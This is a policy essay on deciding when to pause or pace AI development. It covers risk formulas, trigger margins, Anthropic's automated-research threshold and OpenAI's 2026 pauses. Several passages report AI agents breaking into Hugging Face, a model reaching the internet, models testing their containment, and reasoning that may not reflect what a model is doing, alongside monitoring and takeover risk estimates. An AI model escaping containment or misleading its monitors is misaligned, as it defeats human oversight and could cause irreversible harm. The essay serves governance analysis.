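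The harm from losing time also depends on how fast safety work reduces risk. Between August and November 2026, the date when Lifland expected automated AI research moved more than two years earlier. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, losing two years of it makes the risk when automated AI research arrives about 2% higher. At 10% a year the risk is 23% higher, and at 50% it is four times as high, so the new date alone isn't enough to judge how much the lost time matters.

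Forecasters have much less evidence about safety than about capability. They can measure capability with time horizons, the ECI and coding uplift, but they have no comparable measure of the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe. The rates in Bostrom's tables are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. The rate may also change as AI improves. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research, the risk might fall faster each year even as the time available shrinks.

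A decision-maker can at least estimate how quickly a pause would reduce the risk by asking each forecaster for the chance of catastrophe if a company launched superintelligence as soon as it could, and the chance if it first paused for two years. If one forecaster answers 30% and 20%, the implied fall in risk is about 18% a year, and by Bostrom's basic rule the best wait is about five years. If a second answers 30% and 29%, the implied fall is less than 2% a year, and the best wait is zero. Under Binder's rule, with the same 0.1% background risk as before, the second forecaster would wait for about a century. The two forecasters agree about the risk of launching as soon as possible and could agree about every date in a capability forecast, but they would want very different policies.

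## Choosing when forecasts disagree

A government considering a pause could needlessly delay the benefits of AI by pausing when development would have gone well anyway, or it could let development continue when only a pause would have prevented a disaster. Making one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely, so the choice depends on how bad each would be as well as on the forecast.

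### Pausing needlessly and pausing too late

Let p be the chance that a pause is needed, and C the cost of a needless one. B is the benefit of a needed pause, after subtracting what the pause itself costs. Pausing is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

If the pause costs the same whether or not it is needed, B + C is the harm it prevents, and the break-even probability is the cost divided by that harm. A pause that costs $1 trillion and would prevent $10 trillion of harm is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 10%.

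| Benefit of a needed pause, compared with the cost of a needless one | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| One third as large | 75% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Disagreements about dates affect p, but often matter less than they seem to. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Suppose that a pause is needed if and only if such AI arrives by then, and that Kokotajlo's estimate is 50%. The two should then make different choices only if the benefit of a needed pause is between one and four times the harm of a needless one. Both should pause if the benefit is ten times the harm, and neither should if it is half the harm.

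Whether a pause is necessary depends on how likely such AI is to end in disaster, as well as on how soon it arrives. Someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 2% chance of ending in disaster if it does, puts the overall chance of disaster at 1%. Someone whose estimates are 20% and 50% puts it at 10%, and so has ten times as much reason to pause, despite expecting such AI later. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how likely disaster is, in particular about how well future AIs will treat people and how much it matters that today's mostly seem nice.

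Some people support a firm policy even though they are very unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, are an example. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They still want governments to intervene aggressively, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

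People also disagree about C. In an interview that Reed summarized for the Effective Altruism Forum, the guest doubted that a pause would halt economic growth, because businesses are far from making full use of the models they already have. He called this unused potential a "product overhang". IFP gives more weight to what a slowdown could sacrifice, including new cures and scientific discoveries that only more advanced AI would bring. Both can be right, since existing models might support years of growth and still be unable to find a particular cure.

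B depends on whether the pause works. If the $1 trillion pause had a 25% chance of preventing the harm, it would prevent $2.5 trillion of harm on average, and the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 40%. Someone who is very worried about AI can therefore still oppose a particular pause.

### Why the early tail matters more than the median

A government can only use a policy that is ready. If the policy takes time L to prepare, the important number is the chance that the milestone arrives within L. As a simple model, suppose the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it has not arrived yet. Arrival times are then exponential, and with a median of m the chance of arriving too early is:

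1 − 2^(−L/m)

| Median arrival | Too late with 6 months' preparation | With 18 months | With 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| 2 years | 16% | 41% | 65% |
| 5 years | 7% | 19% | 34% |
| 10 years | 3% | 10% | 19% |

If a forecast has a five-year median and follows an exponential distribution, an 18-month program has nearly a one in five chance of finishing too late. The exponential is only a rough guide. A forecaster with the same median who is certain that nothing will happen in the first two years would give the program no chance of being late. Officials should therefore ask forecasters directly for the chance of arrival before the policy is ready.

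Waiting a year before starting the 18-month program raises the chance of being too late by about 18 percentage points if the median forecast is one year, 17 points if it is two years and 11 points if it is five. These increases differ much less than the medians do, so people with quite different timelines can agree that a year's delay has a serious downside, provided they agree that the program is worth having.

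Preparation also can't start until officials notice that they need it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, points out that institutions are bad at recognizing exponential growth. The International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. If officials take a year to recognize the need, an 18-month program will finish two and a half years after the need arose.

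When the median is short, looking for a faster policy can be better than starting a slow one sooner. With a one-year median, cutting preparation from 18 months to six lowers the chance of being too late from 65% to 29%. Jurkovic (2026) takes this approach in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. He thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody slows development, and that in many futures only a pause or very strict pacing within six to 12 months would avert catastrophe. He therefore recommends persuading AI companies to act without the government, or lobbying California for a law or an executive order. He would turn to Congress and the White House if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

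Jurkovic's advice follows from his dates, but it would be harmful if everyone followed it and the dates were wrong. If superintelligence does not become possible until 2031, the slower work that people dropped in 2026 might have been more useful than a campaign for an immediate pause. The technical work he recommends depends less on the dates. For example, independent assessments of how companies divide their compute would help with a pause in either 2027 or 2031.

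### Precaution and permissionless innovation

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle prohibits anything that might threaten public safety until its developer proves that it is safe. Nobody can prove this about a technology that does not exist yet, so the strict form would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock reject it because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the harm from regulating against the harm from failing to regulate.

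A better argument for precaution is that some failures may be irreversible. Reed's guest pointed out that developers can try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but a serious enough alignment failure may leave nobody able to correct it. In the break-even formula, this makes B enormous and the required probability tiny. Some scholars go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, which would justify precaution at any probability above zero.

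Winter and Bullock raise two objections to this conclusion. Stopping research in democracies might not make catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue theirs. AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so its possible benefits could be unlimited too. If B and C are both infinite, the formula has no answer. This is a good reason to avoid infinities, but it doesn't make the benefits and losses equal. A decision still requires estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how likely it is to prevent one.

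Winter and Bullock start from the rule of thumb that new technologies usually benefit society in the long run. The historical record supports this for ordinary inventions, but it is weak evidence about the chance of extinction, because no society could have recorded an invention that wiped it out.

Permissionless innovation starts from the opposite presumption. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, wants governments to enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards, without new restrictions on AI. His approach assumes that people can correct most mistakes after they appear, and that regulators who act earlier will often guess wrong. Decent evidence supports the second assumption. In 1992, the United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. The country's hands-off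 approach to the early internet worked better. Winter and Bullock also describe the argument that regulation made nuclear power, which could have been cheap and clean, too expensive to build, and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The first assumption is harder to defend if AI becomes as powerful as many people expect. Winter and Bullock note that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power. They think support for permissionless innovation usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become that powerful. That position is consistent for people who have the doubt, but anyone who expects very powerful AI needs another reason to think its worst failures will be correctable.

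### Building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy between the two, which they call radical optionality. Governments would restrict AI very little now but spend heavily on being able to restrict it later. The strategy has four premises:

- There is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
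- Governments will have to oversee any technology that matters this much to national security.
- Building the institutions to do so takes years.

The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of improving how humanity handles its most important invention. They worry more about hindering innovation, so most of their measures concern information. They recommend that companies report test results and security measures to the government, that independent auditors check these reports, and that federal law protect employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law. They describe the burden of one earlier federal proposal, which the government later abandoned, as about five companies each sending an email every few months.

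They also want rules that regulators can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold much sooner than a legislature, which would have needed months if it could do so at all.

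Radical optionality is attractive because people with very different timelines can support it, but the option has to be usable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on the economic theory of real options, which concerns the value of being able to postpone a decision. According to earlier research it cites, a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the right to act later is credible, the possible losses are limited, and there is a meaningful decision left to make later. A government that collects reports but has no legal power to stop a training run does not have the option to pause.

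The strategy also assumes that the need to act will become clear in time. If AI research speeds up over a few months, the evidence may still be ambiguous when the last chance to act passes. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, but their essay gives officials little help in recognizing when that has happened. They published it in April 2026, seven months before METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Someone who agreed with all four premises in April could reasonably have concluded in November that it was time for restrictions.

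Their case for unlimited spending also resembles the precautionary argument they criticize, since both multiply a small probability by enormous stakes. They can correctly reply that wasting public money does less damage than wrongly halting a useful technology, but institutions can also do harm. The essay warns that regulatory systems are hard to change once they start, and this applies to an agency with broad emergency powers as much as to a licensing rule.

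### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

IFP's August 2026 report on the AI employees' letter found decent evidence that companies were moving toward fully automated AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They looked for measures that a government would not regret if the danger turned out to be small. Each measure had to meet five criteria:

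- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

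One of the 23 measures would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. If a badly handled transition would cost $1 trillion, an $84 million budget would pay for itself even if it lowered the chance of that outcome by only about one in 12,000 each year.

Spending on defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics also passes easily, because both are dangerous with or without automated research. IFP's proposed consortium for verification technology is less certain to be useful. The technology would let rivals check how each other's chips are being used, and by optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on it. Most of this work will have been unnecessary if nobody ever wants a limit on AI. The consortium still passes the third criterion because it is cheap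 and because a government that did want a limit could not build the technology quickly.

Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which are also among the 23, are harder to call low-regret. They cost chip companies sales whether or not automated research proves dangerous. They might also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that if the United States expects to need a global treaty, it should stop antagonizing China.

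IFP treats pacing as a conditional policy. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and at what level. If a company reached that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research, to defenses, or to spreading the AI that already exists. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. A government that agrees on such a plan early is also less likely to act at the right time with a bad policy, a third mistake that the break-even formula leaves out. IFP fears that a frightened public will demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centers, which would slow dangerous research but also keep people from using AI to solve other problems.

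### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organizations will set. For example, AI may well find drug candidates much faster, but new drugs also have to pass clinical trials that take years. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who only point them out. They would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor laid out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

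They agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they disagree with critics of the industry who treat slower capability growth as the main way to keep people safe. They want a range of defenses, and they call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents had written.

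Six days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gave a far more urgent forecast. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano's position as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as possible.

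Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, so that a later pause remains possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. Christiano expects better security to take months, possibly six to 12. If a company builds a dangerous system before then and tries to slow down, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead, so the company might feel unable to stop.

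The lead-time formula helps explain why he would not fix security while research continues. He gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down, which implies an 18% chance within six months if arrival times are exponentially distributed. If security took six months to a year to fix, companies that kept going at full speed would face an 18% to 33% chance that superintelligence arrived before they could protect it.

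These positions mostly concern different settings, so they conflict less than they appear to. Hospitals, courts and employers will slow AI's effects on the economy. Far fewer outside institutions can slow an AI company that automates its own research, since it doesn't need a clinical trial to test a training method. The first effects of Christiano's scenario would occur inside data centers, before most of the world had adopted the resulting systems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore give strong reason to expect that AI's benefits will take time to arrive, but much weaker reason to expect that companies will keep control of AI.

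If institutions are the bottleneck, a six-month pause in frontier research also delays AI's benefits less than it seems to, because doctors and companies would still be learning to use the models they had. Kapoor and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their premise. The same premise may also reduce the benefit of a pause, if society can build defenses faster than AI can cause harm. The growing chasm matters more for the dispute with Christiano, because an AI that can't do open-ended research can't take over a company's research program. AI has since proved famous conjectures, but a computer can check those proofs, so they don't show whether AI can do open-ended research.

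Christiano admits that few people share his view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote on November 30 that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei and Lifland both take seriously the possibility of very fast progress. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe, which affects B.

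Christiano estimates a 10% risk of takeover. If his proposed pause would remove a third of that risk, the break-even formula makes it worthwhile as long as a takeover would be at least 30 times as bad as the harm from the pause. At a 1% risk, a takeover would have to be at least 300 times as bad. Most people would consider a permanent loss of human control worse than that. A skeptic who accepts the 10%, or even 1%, therefore has to argue mainly that the pause would not reduce the risk or that it would create another.

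### When uncertainty favors waiting

A government can be right to wait for clearer evidence even when the danger is serious. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm, a disaster does 10, and there is a 20% chance that AI development is on a dangerous path. Pausing now does 1 unit of harm for certain, and never pausing does 2 on average. If the government could wait a year, learn for certain whether the path was dangerous, and pause only if necessary, the average harm would be 0.2.

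But the chance to act might disappear during that year. Let w be the chance that, on the dangerous path, it is too late to pause by the time the government knows. Waiting is still better than pausing now if:

w < (1 − p) × C / (p × B)

In the example, C is 1 and B is 9, so waiting is better as long as w is below 44%. Suppose the government needs a year to learn and six months to prepare. If the dangerous system's median arrival time is two years, it has a 41% chance of arriving within those 18 months, so waiting is slightly better. If preparation takes 18 months instead of six, the government needs 30 months in total, the chance rises to 58%, and pausing now is better. Preparing during the year of learning can therefore make waiting the better choice, because it shortens the time the government needs afterward.

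The calculation assumes that a year of waiting will show which forecast is right. If the government learns nothing in that year and then pauses anyway, waiting has only allowed time for the disaster to happen before the pause. Climate economists face the same tradeoff. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may come soon.

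Evidence about AI has been arriving quickly but unevenly. METR learned more about automated research in eleven weeks at Anthropic than outsiders had learned in years, but some evidence about misalignment may appear only after a dangerous system exists. A government can also seek information instead of waiting for it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a similar choice for companies, which can test AI on a small scale instead of adopting it fully or doing nothing. A government might learn more about enforcement from a short trial pause by a few companies than from a year of discussion.

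Waiting might also help the public understand why a pause is needed. One argument in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was that if a pause began now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake, which could make the pause hard to sustain. This is a serious argument for waiting, but it depends on there being a warning that is clear enough to persuade people and mild enough to leave time to respond.

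A government that can't wait for forecasters to agree can look for a rule that works across a range of forecasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe won't exceed a set limit and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. In the paper's main scenario, the final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without new safety knowledge, so researchers have to halve the risk 5.8 times. If all the company's compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development normally takes 18 months, and the permitted delay extends this to 30. Because 17 months is about 57% of 30, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as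 the scenario assumes. A regulator who can't rule out a lower figure should decide in advance which promise to break.

Under Gan's approach, which favors learning early, the company first spends all its compute on safety, then follows its original development path later than planned. Its compute quadruples every year, so after a one-year delay, following the original path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the company can use much of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only a little more productive than the minimum, this approach lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more useful than either percentage.

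A pause late in development can be more productive than an early one, as in Bostrom's model, because researchers then have better systems to study. But it can't undo the risks people took before it began. While a pause lasts, it removes the danger of building a stronger system, but existing systems can still cause harm for as long as people use them.

### Applying the same test to acceleration

A government deciding whether to accelerate could also mistakenly speed up development that turns out to be dangerous, or hold back development that would have been safe. Waiting is again better if it brings useful information and the government can still accelerate afterward.

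AI development can usually resume after a pause, since the chips and the researchers will still be there next year. But some of the losses are permanent, because people die while they wait for a cure, and this expected harm is greater when the forecast medical benefits are large. Still, delay doesn't usually deprive everyone of those benefits forever, as extinction would.

The case for a pause is weaker if the pause might last much longer than planned, as opponents fear from the history of nuclear power. Suppose a needed pause would do nine times as much good as a needless one-year pause would do harm. A one-year pause is then worthwhile if the probability that it is needed exceeds 10%. Now suppose the pause has a 10% chance of lasting 20 years, so that the expected delay is 2.9 years. If the harm grows in proportion to the delay and the benefit stays the same, the break-even probability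 rises to 24%. The danger that a pause will become permanent is thus one of the best arguments for acceleration, and a reason to agree before a pause starts on how it would end.

Acceleration can be just as hard to reverse. Nobody can take back an algorithm that rivals have stolen or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If faster development turns out to be a mistake, a later pause would start with more dangerous capabilities and more developers able to continue. Christiano's concern about security is even more relevant here, because companies would be making rapid improvements on systems they already fail to protect.

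A government can accelerate the use of existing AI with much less risk of this kind. Reforming clinical trials would bring patients drugs that today's models helped find, whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2040. The case for new power plants and data centers is more mixed. They take years to build, so a government that might want faster progress later has to start early. During a pause, they could serve customers of existing models, but they would also give companies more compute for automated research once the pause ended.

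## Setting the conditions that start and end a pause

A government that can't rely on any predicted date can decide in advance what it will do if it observes a particular condition. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord compared advanced AI to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years or more. The town below needs an evacuation plan that starts at the first signs of an eruption. It should also build defenses against the lava, in case it has time to finish them. A trigger for a pause is like the evacuation plan, which can work without a known eruption date as long as the signs appear early enough for everyone to leave.

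Setting a trigger therefore still requires forecasts of how far the measure could rise between readings and how long the response will take. These forecasts cover months instead of decades, so people can check them much sooner.

### The margin a trigger needs

Suppose a government decides that no company may build AI with a time horizon above 1,000 hours until certain safeguards exist. Time horizons double every four months, testers measure them every three months, and the response takes two months, because officials have to confirm the result, issue an order and see that training stops. In the worst case, AI passes the trigger the day after a test. The next test finds this three months later, and the pause takes effect two months after that. During those five months the horizon grows by a factor of:

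2^(5/4) ≈ 2.4

The government therefore has to set the trigger at about 420 hours. If it waited for a reading of 1,000 hours, the horizon could reach 2,400 before the pause began. With T as the time between tests, R as the response time and D as the doubling time, the general rule is:

margin = 2^((T + R) / D)

| Change from the base case | Margin | Trigger for a 1,000-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 times | 420 hours |
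| Tests every month | 1.7 times | 595 hours |
| Response takes two weeks | 1.8 times | 545 hours |
| Response takes six months | 4.8 times | 210 hours |
| Horizon doubles every two months | 5.7 times | 177 hours |
| True horizon may be twice the reading | 4.8 times | 210 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the margin. The doubling time is also the hardest input to get right, because the relevant figure is the doubling time after AI passes the trigger, when AI may be speeding up its own development. Imprecise tests can affect the margin even more. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times METR's best estimate. A government that allowed for an error that large would need a 13-fold margin and a trigger of about 76 hours.

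The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability often jumps when a company finishes a new model. If the largest plausible jump is bigger than the margin, either the margin should be made large enough to cover it or testers should examine models during training.

Testers can also schedule tests by progress instead of by the calendar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes its earlier rules. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after a model's initial training. The previous limit was three months, which Anthropic found led its teams to test often instead of well. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because it believed nobody yet knew enough about evaluations to say how large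 a buffer should be.

An advantage of a rule based on compute is that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes 7.6 months to grow fourfold. At double that pace, it takes 3.8 months.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its August 2026 report described its models as of July 15. An outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5, almost four months after that date. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 1.9. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had also saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a trigger based on them could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

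### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The most closely watched trigger in 2026 was the one for automated research in Anthropic's policy. The company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is close to the definition of SAR. The second is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

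- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
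- If the trend continued, progress would probably speed up even more.

Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

The second route matters because AI could greatly speed up research without being able to replace everyone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's previous risk report had overlooked this possibility.

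Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded the case in which AI makes research far more productive, but new ideas become so much harder to find that overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of a runaway process. That purpose is reasonable, but the exclusion makes the threshold harder to meet and adds another question that measurement alone can't answer. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

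The next few months showed how difficult it is to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below 2, but according to Brinsa, its private best estimate was only just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It also thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

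Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors had to describe the risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. The first, on October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 the company added that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. METR had reported a doubled pace and attributed most of it to AI, and she could see no other condition in the policy that remained unmet.

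On November 10, Anthropic announced in a third version that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

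Letting the trigger depend on expectations is a sensible response to measurement lag, because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. But the trigger then depends on a forecast again, and outsiders can't check this one. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts of this kind, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

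### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic does not have to pause. Its policy instead lists things the company plans to do on its own:

- fund ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and by AI systems
- assess the alignment of its models systematically
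- make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders to whom it pays bounties
- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party

The policy also recommends that every frontier developer be able to show at this point that even state-backed attackers and malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone.

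Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is not being careful enough. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

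Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place, and it had committed not to train models without adequate ones. Anthropic (2026) replaced this system on February 24, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

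Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have merit. Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But a commitment to stop is valuable mainly because it holds even when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its commitment nine months before it announced that it had crossed the line. Other companies and governments now have less reason to believe any such promise that a company can rewrite by itself.

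The people who decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold have a large stake in the answer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company in that position would bear most of the harm from a needless pause, while the rest of the world would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The company will therefore tend to set its triggers too high even if everyone involved is honest, which is a good argument for having someone else set the triggers and judge whether they have been met.

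### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI actually stopped work three times between July and September.

| Start | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Different for each job |
| Announced August 18 | The break-in, and signs that the Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for some work |
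| September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Until October 1 |

The August pause came closest to having a trigger planned in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level in some area of risk, even if the company never intends to release it. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then isolated its research environments more strictly, tested them with simulated attacks, and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which sufficiently capable models use tools. The monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

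Work resumed in stages, so "two-week pause" accurately describes only part of what happened. OpenAI first moved safety and alignment jobs to the more secure environments. When it announced that the two weeks were over, many Astra jobs had not restarted, and the largest planned training run was on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

About a month after that announcement, a model got onto the internet again. Either the new controls had a gap or OpenAI had not finished installing them. The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also wrote that its strongest models continually test the containment and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

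These cases are good evidence that a company can stop quickly, restart selectively and survive commercially, but weaker evidence that triggers work. All three pauses followed a security failure, and each time OpenAI decided for itself when conditions were good enough to resume. A few weeks is also too short to show whether a company would hold back while a rival overtook it.

OpenAI now has a much faster trigger for individual training runs and tests. Its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping under uncertainty is practical here because a mistaken halt sets one job back by a few hours.

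The alerts depend partly on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere showing that this reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to keep models from learning to lie in their reasoning. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, so misleading reasoning would not necessarily prevent an alert.

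### Four ways to pace development

A trigger also needs a response worked out in advance. The AI Futures Project makes four proposals for the United States, ranging from a crude, easy one to a precise, difficult one.

The easiest pause to impose is a full halt, in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group thinks the government could impose one today with hardly any preparation. It sees the halt as a stopgap until officials are ready for a rule that allows some training.

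The second proposal sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A company could get around the first minimum by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, or by training on records of its customers' use. The group would prohibit both and check compliance by placing auditors inside companies with the same access as a trusted employee.

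A different problem with the safety minimum is that a regulator can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The proposal avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results, so a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers may then avoid running safety experiments on the company's real code to keep it secret, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once auditors had found a workable balance.

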